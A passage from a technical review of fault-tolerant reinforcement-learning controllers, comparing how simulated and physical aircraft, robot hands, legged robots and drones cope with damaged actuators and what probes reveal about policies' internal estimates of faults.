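First, a *teacher* policy learned through reinforcement learning, using the aircraft's ordinary measurements and about 35 numbers describing its true physical properties. The simulator changed these numbers at intervals during each flight. For example, it cut the lift that the wing gains with angle of attack to as little as 60 per cent of normal, raised some kinds of drag up to threefold, halved the ailerons' effect or removed the rudder's.

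They then recorded the teacher's flights, deleted the physical properties from the recordings and trained a *student* on what remained. The student, a transformer with about 800,000 weights, learned to predict good commands from the last 60 steps (six seconds) of measurements, commands and rewards. An extra term in its training discouraged commands that let the flight errors grow.

The tests introduced seven faults during flight, with 100 flights per fault. The table shows the percentage of flights that crashed. The randomized policy trained on the same variations as the teacher but without access to the true properties. The standard autopilot is a conventional design with fixed settings. In the last column, a learned policy trained on the same variations adjusts the autopilot's settings during flight.

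| Fault | Transformer student | Randomized policy | Policy trained on a healthy aircraft | Standard autopilot | Autopilot with learned settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rudder jammed at 15° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 32 |
| Aileron at half effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Elevator limited to 5% of its range | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Landing gear deployed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| Shifted centre of gravity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 | 20 |
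| Damaged tail | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 | 8 |
| Damaged wing | 4 | 9 | 100 | 92 | 60 |

The standard autopilot is a weak baseline for the comparison of 4 per cent with 92 because it was not designed for a damaged wing. The policy trained on a healthy aircraft is a more informative baseline. It never crashed under the first six faults, so surviving them did not require fault training. With the damaged wing it crashed in every flight, while the randomized policy crashed in 9 per cent. This is good evidence that varied training can prevent a collapse in performance.

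However, the randomized policy's average penalty for flying off target was 13 per cent larger than the healthy-trained policy's on an undamaged aircraft, and 28 per cent larger with the shifted centre of gravity. The student had the smallest penalty of all the controllers in every test. It also scored about as well as the teacher, so six seconds of history apparently carried enough information to replace direct knowledge of the damage.

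Memory alone was not enough to hold altitude accurately with a damaged wing. Giral and colleagues also trained a recurrent network as the student, and its altitude error after wing damage averaged 1,265 feet, compared with 177 feet for the transformer. The two were much closer on a healthy aircraft. All these flights were simulated, with modest wind gusts and sensor noise.

### Leaving faults out: the Delft business jet

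Researchers at Delft University of Technology trained a policy only on a healthy simulated Cessna Citation business jet and then injected faults, as in the 2022 study with the ailerons and the sliding cargo. This shows how well a policy can handle faults without training on any.

Gavra and van Kampen (2024), in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, compared a single policy with a population of 50 policies improved by selection, crossover and mutation as well as by ordinary learning. They tested six faults: iced wings, a shifted centre of gravity, limited ailerons, a limited elevator, a weakened elevator and a jammed rudder. In the aileron test, the ailerons could move only 1 degree either way, but the single policy commanded almost 10 degrees. Gavra and van Kampen described it as "unaware of the fault". The best policy from the population stayed within the 1-degree limit and had a 45 per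 cent smaller tracking error.

The better policy had not recognised the fault either; its gentle commands happened to fit within the limit. Gavra and van Kampen also picked the best member of the population for each fault after seeing the results, and in flight nobody would know which one to pick. They suggest choosing a policy during the flight as future work. With the rudder jammed, even the best member did slightly worse than the single policy.

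Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control*, a master's thesis, tested ten faults on the same type of aircraft. The main policy came from an algorithm that Homola, Li and van Kampen (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, had introduced. In this algorithm the critic estimates the whole distribution of possible returns, and training rates each action by

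$$Q_V = Q + \mu\,\sigma_Q,$$

where $Q$ is the average return, $\sigma_Q$ its spread and $\mu$ a setting. A positive $\mu$ favours uncertain actions and a negative one avoids them. Homola and colleagues found that preferring low uncertainty improved learning and fault tolerance. Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia got the best tracking with a positive $\mu$ that faded to zero during training, so the right setting is still an open question.

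The "uncertainty" $\sigma_Q$ describes how much returns vary in the critic's experience, and it is used only during training, to shape the policy. In flight, the policy outputs only positions for the elevator, ailerons and rudder, so it gives no warning when it meets conditions it cannot handle.

Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia then added a small learning program that keeps changing the last layer of the controller in flight. Every hundredth of a second it updates a simple local model,

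$$\Delta x_{t+1} \approx F\,\Delta x_t + G\,\Delta u_t,$$

where $\Delta x$ is a change in the aircraft's motion and $\Delta u$ a change in the commands. The matrix $G$ describes how strongly, and in which direction, each control surface currently moves the aircraft. The program uses it to work out how to change the controller's weights. This differs from an adaptive policy, whose weights stay fixed.

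The table gives the average error in pitch, roll and sideslip as a percentage of a reference range.

| Condition | Fixed policy | With learning in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy aircraft | 8.3% | 2.6% |
| Elevator limited to 2.5° | 9.7% | 6.0% |
| Horizontal tail 30% less effective | 12.0% | 4.1% |
| Ice | 8.9% | 2.9% |
| Rudder jammed at 15° | 67.1% | 28.7% |

The fixed policy lost little accuracy with the limited elevator or with ice, although it had not been trained on either. A jammed rudder was much harder to handle, and two other fixed policies had errors of 72 and 300 per cent with this fault. Learning in flight restored much of the control of pitch and roll, but no controller could correct the sideslip without a working rudder. Limiting the ailerons to 5 degrees made no difference, but this test was almost uninformative because the policies never needed more than about half of that.

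Learning in flight also created risks. When the elevator lost 90 per cent of its effect, one of the three learning controllers drove its commands to their limits and lost control. Another oscillated and tracked worse than its fixed version. The third, the uncertainty-aware version, partly followed the pitch commands.

The fixed policy could not follow its commands with an inverted elevator, which raises the nose when the command should lower it. Each correction then increases the error, which calls for a larger correction in the same wrong direction. Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia tried ten settings for the learning program and adopted one of the five that kept the aircraft under control, though with large errors. That choice depended on the same faults, so only the fixed policy's results count as tests on unseen faults.

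### Limits of a fault list

A simulator can include the inverted elevator only if someone thinks to add it. Randomizing an elevator's effect between 50 and 100 per cent of normal never reverses its sign, however many flights the policy trains on. Adversaries are also limited to the faults their designers let them cause. The Gremlin can find the most harmful error in the angle-of-attack reading, but it cannot jam a rudder, because it controls only that one sensor. Programs that widen the training ranges automatically also vary only the properties on the designer's list.

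The number of possible fault conditions grows quickly when joints can fail together. If each of the robot hand's nine joints either works or doesn't, there are $2^9 = 512$ combinations. If a broken joint can freeze at any of ten angles, each joint has 11 possible conditions and the hand has $11^9$, or about 2.4 billion. Yang and colleagues rely on different combinations needing partly similar responses, so that practice on a hard combination also helps with others. Their results support this for pairs of broken joints. They did not test three broken joints at once, a condition that can make turning the valve impossible.

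A longer list can also make the policy more cautious. In Okamoto and colleagues' experiments, the schedule that went from hard to easy at a fixed rate raised the average score above that of fault-free training but shortened the distance walked. The robot earned a reward at every step for not falling, so it could make up for slow walking by staying upright. The researchers had already changed an earlier reward that the robot received even after falling. Some machines may be worth making more cautious for the sake of safety, but the average score alone would not have shown that the robot walked less far.

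Fault training can increase crashes. In Giral and colleagues' tests, letting a trained policy adjust the standard autopilot's settings raised the crash rate from 20 to 32 per cent with a jammed rudder and from 4 to 16 per cent with a weakened aileron, though it lowered the rate from 92 to 60 per cent with a damaged wing.

A policy that copes well may also hide the fault from the crew. Okamoto and colleagues and Giral and colleagues both count it as an advantage that their controllers need no separate fault detector. Omitting the detector removes a complicated component that could fail, but the crew also loses a warning that could have prompted them to land. With learning in flight, the Citation with ice had an attitude error of only 2.9 per cent, close to the 2.6 per cent on a healthy aircraft, so anyone judging the flight by attitude alone would have seen little wrong. Yet the aircraft was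 steadily losing speed and then altitude, because the controller did not operate the throttle.

Some of these controllers already calculate a signal that could serve as a warning. Giral and colleagues' transformer weighted measurements evenly on a healthy aircraft, but after a failure it gave more weight to those taken since. Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia's learning program discards its confidence in the local model when the residual exceeds a threshold, so that it can relearn quickly. Neither system reports this information. A designer could also train an extra output to name the fault, since the correct label is available in simulation, but that output might misidentify a fault it wasn't trained on as one it was.

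### Carrying over to unlisted faults

The best argument for fault training is that a designer can list effects instead of causes. A bird strike, a collision and a cracked spar are different events, but a controller only has to deal with what they do to the forces on the aircraft. The usual equation for the force that rolls an aircraft shows how this works:

$$C_l = c_0 + c_\beta\,\beta + c_p\,\hat p + c_r\,\hat r + c_{\text{ail}}\,\delta_a + c_{\text{rud}}\,\delta_r.$$

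Here $\beta$ is the sideslip angle, $\hat p$ and $\hat r$ are the roll and yaw rates scaled by wingspan and airspeed, and $\delta_a$ and $\delta_r$ are the positions of the ailerons and rudder. Each coefficient determines how strongly its variable rolls the aircraft. Giral and colleagues varied these coefficients independently, without simulating any particular accident. A policy that has learned to handle any combination of values within the ranges can handle an accident nobody anticipated, provided the resulting coefficients fall within those ranges.

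The seven test faults were specific combinations that training did not deliberately produce, but some were closer to the training conditions than their names suggest. Training could remove the rudder's effect entirely and add a constant turning force, which together come close to a jammed rudder. Most of the changes in the damaged wing also fell within the training ranges. For example, the wing had 70 per cent of its normal lift response, and training had gone as low as 60 per cent.

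But the wing damage also reversed the sign of two coefficients, $c_\beta$ and $c_r$, which training had only multiplied by numbers between 0.5 and 3. The student's 4 per cent crash rate is therefore better evidence of carry-over than a test entirely inside the ranges would be. How much better depends on how strongly those two coefficients affect the flight, which Giral and colleagues did not test separately. They also tested only one amount of wing damage, so the result does not show how much more the controller could tolerate.

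The walking robot provides a cleaner test of a larger fault. Okamoto and colleagues trained it only on legs with at least half their strength, but it could still walk with a leg that had almost none. It scored higher with this weak leg than it did after training that included dead legs.

Yang and colleagues tested whether a policy trained only with frozen joints could also handle random noise in the commands to a physical hand. It succeeded in 77 per cent of 30 trials, against 10 per cent for the ordinary policy. However, the ordinary policy had failed on the physical hand in an earlier experiment even with every joint working, so some of the difference may come from the fault-trained policy transferring better from simulation to a real machine.

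In all of these successes, the fault changes how the machine responds to commands. None of the studies tests whether training with weak actuators or damaged wings also prepares a policy for a false sensor reading, which doesn't change the machine's response but gives the policy wrong information about it.

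## Measurements inside a policy: the robot hand with a broken joint

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) studied what an adaptive policy infers about the machine it controls. They disabled joints of the simulated hand in the middle of its task. In separate experiments, they trained small networks to predict physical properties, such as the size of the cube, from the policy's memory. They did not examine the memory this way after disabling a joint, so the study does not show whether the policy mistook the break for something else.

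### What the hand's policy can sense

The hand has five fingers and 20 motor-driven joints. Ordinary software plans how to solve the cube, and the policy carries out the plan in two kinds of step. A *flip* brings a different face of the cube to the top, and a *rotation* turns the top face by 90 degrees. On the physical hand, the best policy completed a 43-step sequence, equivalent to solving one of the hardest possible scrambles, in 2 of 10 trials. It completed at least half the sequence in 6 of the 10.

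The policy is a recurrent network whose memory layer has 1,024 units. About 12 times a second, it receives noisy measurements of the fingertips' positions and of the cube's position, orientation and face angles, and sends a new command to each joint. It doesn't receive the angles of the hand's joints, so a stuck joint affects its inputs only indirectly, when a fingertip or the cube fails to move as expected. A weak motor or a stiff tendon can have a similar effect, and training varied motor force and tendon stiffness.

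### Automatic domain randomization

In *automatic domain randomization*, a program widens the range of each simulated property $\lambda_i$ as the policy improves. The range runs from $\phi_i^L$ to $\phi_i^H$. At first the two ends are equal, so training starts with a single simulated hand, calibrated to the physical one.

To test one end of a property's range, the program sets the property to that extreme value and draws all the others at random as usual. After collecting 240 results for that end, it calculates the average number of steps the policy completed per episode. If the average is at least 20, the program moves the end outwards by a small fixed amount. If it is 10 or fewer, the program moves the end inwards. The ranges keep growing as long as the policy performs well enough at their ends. By the end of training, after about 13,000 simulated years of practice, gravity varied from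 6 to 14 m/s² and the cube's mass from 36 to 158 g.

Akkaya and colleagues measured the breadth of training by the average logarithm of the ranges' widths,

$$H = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\left(\phi_i^H - \phi_i^L\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of properties. On an easier task, turning a plain block to as many as 50 target orientations in a row, broader training went with better results on the physical hand. Three snapshots from one training run, taken as the ranges widened, averaged 1.4, 3.2 and 13.3 successes. A policy from a much longer and larger run averaged 32.0. The later policies had also trained for longer, so breadth was not the only difference between them.

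To cover effects that were not on the program's list of properties, Akkaya and colleagues mixed the policy's commands with those of a network that had random weights:

$$a = (1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{policy}} + \alpha\,a_{\text{random}}.$$

The simulator drew a new random network for each episode, and $\alpha$ could differ from joint to joint, so some simulated hands had joints that only partly responded to the policy's commands. Training also varied how far the joints could move. The variations did not include a completely immobile joint, but the policy had been trained on related defects.

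### An old policy on a changed hand

The ranges of conditions used in training can stop covering the real machine even when nothing breaks. Akkaya and colleagues showed this by re-running a block-turning policy that OpenAI had trained for an earlier version of the setup. Since then, engineers had extended the rubber on the fingertips, enlarged a pulley in the wrist, upgraded the parts that keep the tendons tight and changed the limits on motor torque. The policy's average fell from 18.8 successes to 4.0, and its median from 13 to 2.

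Each average comes from ten trials, and the original trials ranged from 1 success to 50, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Akkaya and colleagues attribute the drop to the changes in the setup but did not test them one at a time. The old policy still averaged 33.8 successes in their updated simulator, compared with 43.4 in the original, so the simulated score was a poor predictor of the result on the real hand.

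They also trained a new policy with the old hand-chosen ranges and compared it with one trained for the same time using automatic randomization. The new policy with the old ranges did slightly better in simulation (42.5 successes against 40.5) but much worse on the physical hand (2.7 against 13.3). A policy with memory and varied training can therefore score well in simulation and still fail after changes that its engineers intended as improvements. The team relied on separate monitoring software to notice real breakages, such as a snapped tendon.

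### Breaking a joint between flips

For the tests of adaptation, the simulated hand performed only flips, up to 50 per trial. Akkaya and colleagues ran 10,000 trials and made a change after the 10th flip and again after the 30th. They recorded how long each flip took and how often the policy failed at it. They averaged the times only over trials that reached all 50 flips, because otherwise trials with difficult simulated hands would have dropped out and the average would have improved even without any learning.

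With no change, the first flip took longest. The time then fell by about 1.6 seconds and levelled off at around 4 seconds per flip. The policy's weights were fixed, so Akkaya and colleagues attribute the improvement to information gathered in its memory.

Wiping the policy's memory slowed the next flip, but the policy then sped up again. The slowdown was smaller than at the start of a trial, and failures stayed close to zero. The paper attributes this to the cube already being well placed in the hand.

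Akkaya and colleagues also redrew all the physical properties while leaving the memory intact. Flips again slowed down and then recovered, but the policy failed more often than after a memory wipe. They suggest that it was still acting on the old physics. This would fit the Bayesian account, in which readings from before a change continue to count. However, the hands that had survived ten flips probably had easier properties than average, so redrawing those properties would by itself raise the failure rate.

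Finally, they prevented one randomly chosen joint from moving partway through each trial. Failures jumped and then gradually declined. In comparison trials with a joint disabled from the start, speed and reliability improved over all 50 flips but never matched those of the healthy hand. When the joint broke mid-trial, performance never quite reached the level of trials in which it had been broken from the start. Trials with rotations instead of flips gave similar results.

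OpenAI's blog post for a general audience, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), summarises the tests more favourably than the technical paper. According to the post, the time per flip falls again "to the previous baseline" after a change. The paper does not support this for broken joints.

### Why a late break may be worse

Akkaya and colleagues offer two hypotheses for the remaining gap. The policy may have "locked-in" some information in its memory and become less able to adjust. It may also have had less time to learn, because a policy whose joint was broken from the start has at least ten more flips of experience with the broken joint.

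On the physical hand, the policy seemed more likely to drop the cube after struggling with one rotation for a while. Akkaya and colleagues suspect that it had "forgotten" what it knew about flips after several seconds with a nearly motionless cube. They did not measure this, but the informal observation is some evidence that the policy's memories do not last very long.

Part of the gap in failure rates could arise without any memory. Suppose, as an invented example in which nothing learns, that a fifth of the joints are crucial. A hand missing one of them fails 30 per cent of the time on each flip, compared with 1 per cent for a hand missing any other joint. Among hands broken from the start, fewer than 3 per cent of those missing a crucial joint get through ten flips. Almost all the hands that reach the 11th flip therefore have minor damage, and they fail about 1.2 per cent of the time on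 that flip. Hands that break just before the 11th flip include all the crucial cases and fail 6.8 per cent of the time. Their failure rate then falls as the worst cases drop out, so the two groups' rates get closer but never quite meet. Akkaya and colleagues saw the same pattern.

The times per flip are better evidence of learning because they leave out failed trials. But a late break gives a badly damaged hand fewer flips in which to fail, so slightly more of these slow hands may reach the 50th flip. The comparison is also uneven after the 30th flip if the first joint stayed disabled when the second one broke, because the hand had then lost two joints and the comparison hand had lost one.

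A fault that begins during a task can also be harder to handle for purely physical reasons. In *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL*, the simulated thruster platform had to reach a position and stay there. One policy received exact information about every fault as soon as it occurred. It succeeded in 82.4 per cent of episodes when four thrusters were faulty from the start, but in only 75.5 per cent when the faults began a quarter of the way through. A policy without memory, and so without outdated information, fell from 66.4 to 61.0 per cent. A policy that received a window of past observations lost more, 15.2 percentage points, which the paper attributes to the time the window needs to fill with new data. Outdated observations may therefore add to the loss, but a late fault lowers the success rate even without them. All the policies in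 that study except the simplest baseline had trained with thruster faults, whereas the hand's policy had not trained with immobile joints.

These results don't test whether the policy misattributes the fault, for example by mistaking a stuck joint for a weak motor. It could make that mistake whether the joint broke before the first flip or after the tenth, so misattribution could be common in both groups without affecting the difference between them. It would instead make hands broken from the start perform worse than healthy ones. They did perform worse, but a hand with a broken joint may be slower even under the best possible policy.

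The policy improved steadily in the trials with an early break, which is evidence against strong misattribution, where the policy settles on a wrong explanation and stops learning. Milder misattribution remains possible, because a wrong explanation such as "this finger is weak" could still lead to better commands.

### What probes found in the memory

A *probe* is a small network trained to read a property from another network's internal activity. Akkaya and colleagues ran the policy in many simulated hands and saved the contents of its memory. They trained probes to predict from the saved contents whether a property was above or below its average, then tested the probes on new simulated hands. Guessing would be right half the time.

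At the start of an episode, the probes did little better than guessing. Within seconds, they could predict the cube's size with more than 80 per cent accuracy, but its mass with only 50–60 per cent. Other probes tested for gravity and the length of the simulator's time step. Nobody had trained the policy to report any of these properties, so it must have picked up information about size while learning its task.

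The probes predicted mass more accurately from the block-turning policy's memory than from the Rubik's cube policy's. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the policies mainly keep the information they need. The block-turning policy tosses the block, so it has to judge the force, while the Rubik's cube policy moves more deliberately. Across four block-turning policies, the probes' accuracy for size also rose from 68 to 83 per cent as the training ranges widened.

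Another probe divided the range of cube sizes into eight equal bins and gave each a probability $q_k$. Its uncertainty is the entropy

$$H(q) = -\sum_{k=1}^{8} q_k \log_2 q_k,$$

which is 3 bits when all eight bins are equally likely. In less than five seconds, the uncertainty fell by about 0.9 bits, and it eventually levelled off at about 2. An uncertainty of 2 bits is like having four equally likely sizes left, or about half the range. Akkaya and colleagues take this to mean that the policy stores only as much as it needs. The limit could also lie in the probe, since a small network may miss information that is present in a less accessible form.

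The eight probabilities always add up to one, so the probe can only assign a memory to some mix of the eight cube sizes and has no output for a stuck joint. If a joint broke and the probe then predicted a large cube, the policy might be treating the break as a large cube, or the break might have produced an unfamiliar memory that the probe misclassified. More bins or a better-trained probe wouldn't solve this, because the probe would need examples of broken joints.

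A successful probe also doesn't show that the policy uses the information. In *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion*, Siekmann, Valluri and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent policies for Cassie, a two-legged robot, with and without randomized physics. They then trained other networks to recover the physical properties from the policies' memories. For the front-to-back position of the pelvis's centre of mass, the average error was 1.77 mm with randomization and 2.99 mm without it. For most other properties, randomization made no difference. A memory of recent movement will contain traces of the physics whether or not the policy has learned to act on them.

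Siekmann and colleagues varied the centre of mass more than any other property. They suggest that one way of walking worked well enough for all the joint masses and damping values in training, so the policies didn't need to estimate the actual values. If so, a policy may have little practice in estimating the property that a fault changes, even when that property was varied in training.

### Estimates in newer walking and flying robots

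More recent studies examine an adaptive policy's estimate in greater detail, and several found that it merges different physical causes. *BarlowWalk* (2025), a study of a walking robot, found that the network's internal representations of uphill slopes and ascending stairs were very similar. Merging them does no harm if the robot needs much the same gait for both.

Merging different causes into one estimate can even help. *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a drone policy that used a learned estimate of disturbances with one that received the supposedly exact values. The learned estimate gave smaller position errors in three of four payload tests. According to the paper, this was because it also absorbed small errors in the payload's mass and placement. This misattribution is harmless, since the correction labeled "payload" also compensated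 for those errors.

Zhang, Zhang and Mueller (2026) addressed the ambiguity in *Interpreting Control Latents for System Identification via Conditional Flow Matching*. Their drone policy summarises its recent history in eight numbers, and they trained a decoder on 20,000 pairs of these summaries and the simulated drones that produced them. Given a new summary, the decoder gradually turns random noise into a complete description of a drone in 19 values, including mass, drag and the effectiveness of each motor. Repeating this from different noise gives a range of drones that could have produced the summary, which can include both a heavy drone and a lighter one with weaker motors.

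To check the descriptions, Zhang and colleagues used each one to set up a conventional controller, then compared its motor commands with the policy's on recordings of real flights. In a fast figure-of-eight, the correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.08 when the decoder gave a single best answer. A single answer can average a heavy drone with one that has weak motors, producing a description of a drone that behaves like neither.

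They also read the estimate when a 100 g payload was suddenly attached off-centre to a hovering 925 g drone. The eight numbers shifted abruptly, and the decoded commands continued to match the policy's, with a correlation of 0.81. In a simulation where the motors responded more slowly than normal, using the decoded drones to adjust a higher-level controller reduced position errors by 23 per cent compared with fixed settings. But a payload isn't a fault, and for the slow motors they measured the quality of control without reporting whether the decoded drones also had slow motors. The decoder could have attributed the slow response to another property and still have improved control.

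Some designers train the policy's estimate on labelled faults. *FT-WBC*'s estimator, for example, gives a fault probability for each of a robot's 12 leg joints. It can indicate that no joint is faulty, but it has no output for a bad sensor. Readable estimates may also reduce performance. In the thruster study, a policy whose estimate was trained to match the true faults succeeded 11 percentage points less often than the best policy that had no fault information.

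That best policy may not estimate faults at all. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* argues that the policy's fault tolerance lies mainly in its fixed weights, because a similar policy without memory did almost as well. If so, a probe may have no mistaken estimate to find. In *CAPABLE*, by contrast, an estimate did help the robot arm recover. With the untrained joint locked, a version trained without the encoder's estimate succeeded 9.7 percentage points less often, though this comparison does not show what the estimate represented.

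*CAPABLE* also points out that training does not determine how ordinary recurrent encoders respond to the failure of a joint that never failed during training. The hand's memory resembles these encoders in this respect. They could attribute the failure to the wrong cause or extrapolate uncontrollably.

### The missing experiment

The evidence from the hand fits slow or incomplete adaptation better than misattribution. The policy improved after the break, and its designers' two hypotheses are both about how quickly it learned. But nobody measured what it inferred from the broken joint, so misattribution remains possible.

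A decisive test would repeat the late break under different conditions. Before each comparison, the simulator would copy the exact positions and speeds of the hand and cube, so that every version started from the same situation. The explanations then predict different results:

| Explanation | Wipe the memory at the break | Insert a memory from a hand with the same joint broken from the start | Allow more time |
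|---|---|---|---|
| Old information persists | Helps | Helps | Helps slowly or not at all |
| The policy has seen too little so far | Doesn't help | Helps | Helps |
| The policy misattributes the break | Helps briefly at most | Doesn't help | Doesn't help |
| The break upsets the grip | Doesn't help | Doesn't help | Helps once the grip recovers |

The inserted memory would have to come from the same stage of a flip, because the memory also records what the hand is doing. Akkaya and colleagues found that groups of memory units became active together during particular movements. Several explanations could be true at once, and the table alone would not be enough to distinguish misattribution from damage that no policy could overcome. A policy trained for the broken joint would show how much performance was recoverable.

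The experimenters would also need to train two probes without changing the policy. They would train the first only on healthy hands, to identify which ordinary condition the memory most resembled, and the second on both healthy and broken hands, so it could detect a break. If the second probe detected the break reliably while the policy continued to act wrongly, the memory would contain the necessary information but the policy would not be using it properly.

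Suppose the first probe indicated a weak motor. The experimenters could give a healthy hand a motor that weak, let the policy adapt to it, and copy the resulting memory into the policy controlling the broken hand. If that policy's commands hardly changed, it had already been acting as if the motor were weak. If replacing its memory with a more suitable one restored performance, the wrong estimate had caused the failure. If no memory they tried helped, the policy probably lacked the skill to control the broken hand.

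A drone would be easier to test than the hand, because eight numbers are simpler to replace than a memory of 1,024 units. The decoder that Zhang and colleagues built already distinguishes mass from motor effectiveness, though it would need more training on motors weaker than any in the policy's training. The best test would use a fault that looks ordinary in a hover but needs a different response in a hard climb. For example, a weak rotor can resemble a steady outside force that tips the drone, but the correction it needs grows with thrust, as with the weak actuator in the wind example. A policy that attributed the fault to the wrong cause would hover well but give wrong commands in the climb, and the experimenters could predict those errors from its estimate.

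## Trials on real drones and legged robots

Each run on a physical robot takes time and may break it, so researchers do tens of trials rather than thousands. In most trials, they change the load, the ground or the propellers but keep every part working.

### Rapid Motor Adaptation on rough ground

Later work followed the pattern of Rapid Motor Adaptation, which estimates hidden conditions from the last half second of movement. Kumar and colleagues tested it on a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot weighing about 12 kg. Indoors, they compared the method with the manufacturer's controller and with the same policy without its adaptation module. They ran five trials of each method per test, but only two if it failed badly, to avoid damaging the robot.

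The adaptive robot crossed uneven foam and a memory-foam mattress in every trial and stepped down 15 cm in 80 per cent of them. The adaptation module's effect was clearest in the payload tests. The robot carried up to 12 kg with a high success rate, although it had trained with no more than 6 kg. Without the module, it rarely fell but could not move forward with more than 8 kg. Under the manufacturer's controller, the robot kept walking above the advertised limit of 5 kg, but sagged and eventually fell as the load grew.

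Outdoors, the robot walked on sand, mud and tall grass without failing. It crossed piles of cement and pebbles in 80 per cent of trials and went down steps on a hiking trail in 70 per cent, although its training included no stairs. Kumar and colleagues attribute some failures to sudden drops on the stairs and to rocks that blocked several legs at once. They recommend adding a camera because the robot could not see obstacles before it hit them.

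They also recorded the module's estimate as a real robot with plastic-wrapped feet walked on an oily sheet, which it crossed in 90 per cent of runs. In one run, two of the eight estimated numbers shifted when the feet began to slip and stayed shifted while the robot was on the oil. The module had therefore responded to a real change, but friction was a property it had trained on.

These trials are good evidence that adaptation helps with ordinary variation and with loads well beyond the training range, but none of them involved a broken part. The percentages are also less precise than they look, because a robot with a true success rate of 55 per cent would succeed in every trial in a set of five about one time in 20.

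### RAPTOR: one policy for ten drones

Eschmann and colleagues trained RAPTOR's recurrent network to imitate 1,000 specialised policies. Training all the policies took about 36 hours on a laptop. The network has only 2,084 weights and a memory of 16 numbers, so it runs on the processor of a 32 g drone.

On one of the ten real drones, the network's average error around a figure of eight was 0.19 m, compared with 0.17 m for a policy trained specifically for that drone. Eschmann and colleagues then disturbed the drones in several ways:

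| Test | Result | Relation to training |
|---|---|---|
| Wind of 7 m/s, with gusts of 10 m/s | No visible instability | Training applied random outside forces |
| 1.2 kg of water bottles | Hovered; followed a course with half that load | Training varied mass widely |
| A hard blow from below | Tilted past 90°, lost height and recovered | Training flights started at tilts of up to 90° |
| A tool resting on top | Returned to its original height | Training applied random outside forces |
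| One, two or three propellers replaced with a different type | Flew stably and followed a course | Outside: all four rotors were always identical |
| A flexible frame | Flew stably | Outside: frames were always rigid |

None of the tests involved a failed motor. The mismatched propellers came closest because they made the rotors unequal, but all four rotors still produced thrust. If one rotor stops, the other three cannot both hold the drone level and keep it from spinning, so the drone needs a different way of flying. Eschmann and colleagues present the disturbance tests as examples and do not give success rates.

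In a separate simulator, Eschmann and colleagues flew a drone whose thrust was about 12 times its weight, although training had only covered ratios up to 5. The drone stayed stable but flew at the wrong height, and capping its thrust at 5 times its weight fixed this. The policy may have underestimated the motors' strength, much as Rabinowitz's networks underestimated rules stronger than those in training. Eschmann and colleagues could have checked this with a simple probe they had trained to estimate the thrust-to-weight ratio from the policy's memory. The probe explained 95 per cent of the variation between simulated drones, but they do not report its estimate for this one.

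The other problem was that some real drones bobbed slowly up and down. Eschmann and colleagues suspect that velocity measurements were arriving late, and a delay of 10 to 30 milliseconds reproduced the bobbing in simulation. The policy relies heavily on changes in velocity to estimate how strongly a drone responds to commands, and in training those measurements were exact and immediate. Late measurements could therefore make its estimate wrong for a healthy drone, which would be misattribution. But delay can make any feedback controller oscillate, even one that makes no such estimate.

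### Compensating for a force without naming its cause

A controller can also correct for a disturbance without identifying it. In *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning*, a recurrent network uses the drone's recent movement and the signals to its four motors to estimate the external force and torque on each of three axes. The policy uses these six numbers to choose its commands, whether they result from a payload or a steady wind.

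The researchers attached weights to a real 31.5 g drone and measured its average position error as it hovered, in metres:

| Controller | No weight | 25% of drone's mass, at the centre | 11% of drone's mass, on one arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without disturbances | 0.074 | 0.160 | 0.089 |
| Trained with random forces | 0.111 | Not flown | Not flown |
| Policy with estimated forces | 0.024 | 0.030 | 0.039 |

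The policy trained with random forces but given no estimate of them shook so much on the unloaded drone that the researchers considered it unsafe to fly with added weights. They attribute the shaking to training that made the policy overreact to sensor noise. The behavior of this one policy is not enough evidence to judge domain randomization in general.

For a payload, diagnosis is unnecessary. The drone needs the same extra thrust whether the weight is a magnet or a battery, and it has thrust to spare. A weak rotor is harder to judge. Suppose one rotor of this drone drops to 80 per cent of its strength. To hover level, each rotor must carry a quarter of the weight, so the weak one needs a command $1/0.8 = 1.25$ times as large as before. An estimator that assumes healthy motors expects this command to produce extra thrust equal to

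$$0.25 \times 0.25 = 6.25\%$$

of the drone's weight. The drone neither rises nor tips, so the estimator infers that something is pulling down on that arm, as a 2 g object under the rotor would.

This explanation is false, but it leads to the right command, and the drone hovers accurately. By the paper's figures for weight and maximum thrust, this kind of compensation could keep the drone level until the rotor fell to about 52 per cent of its strength, when full power would only just carry a quarter of the weight. Until then, anyone watching the drone's position would see almost nothing wrong. The cause hardly matters for choosing the next command, but it matters a great deal for deciding whether to land, because a cracked blade may break off, while a 2 g object will not get heavier.

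Two other features of the design could also hide damage. The researchers measured the estimator's output on an undisturbed drone in three short flights, then subtracted that offset. They attribute the offset partly to motor wear, so subtracting it could also remove evidence of a motor that was already weak. The controller also keeps adjusting its estimate of the vertical force while the drone is at the wrong height, so a gradual loss of thrust would register as added weight. The researchers acknowledge that the estimator assumes identical motors and may become less accurate as they wear or degrade, but they did not test this.

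### Separating a short shock from a lasting change

Some controllers keep learning during flight, so a knock that lasts a tenth of a second can alter the learned model, and the drone then keeps correcting for a force that is no longer there. Tan and Tzoumas (2026) propose a remedy in *Dual Gradient Consensus for Adaptive Learning to Transient Out-of-Distribution Disturbances*, but they have tested it only in simulation.

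Their program predicts the disturbance 50 times a second and compares the prediction with what the drone's movement implies. From the error it calculates a gradient $g$, which determines how to adjust the model's weights. It keeps the last 20 gradients (0.4 seconds) as a long memory and the last five (0.1 seconds) as a short one. It then compares the new gradient with the average $\bar g$ of each memory:

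$$\cos(g, \bar g) = \frac{g \cdot \bar g}{\|g\|\,\|\bar g\|}.$$

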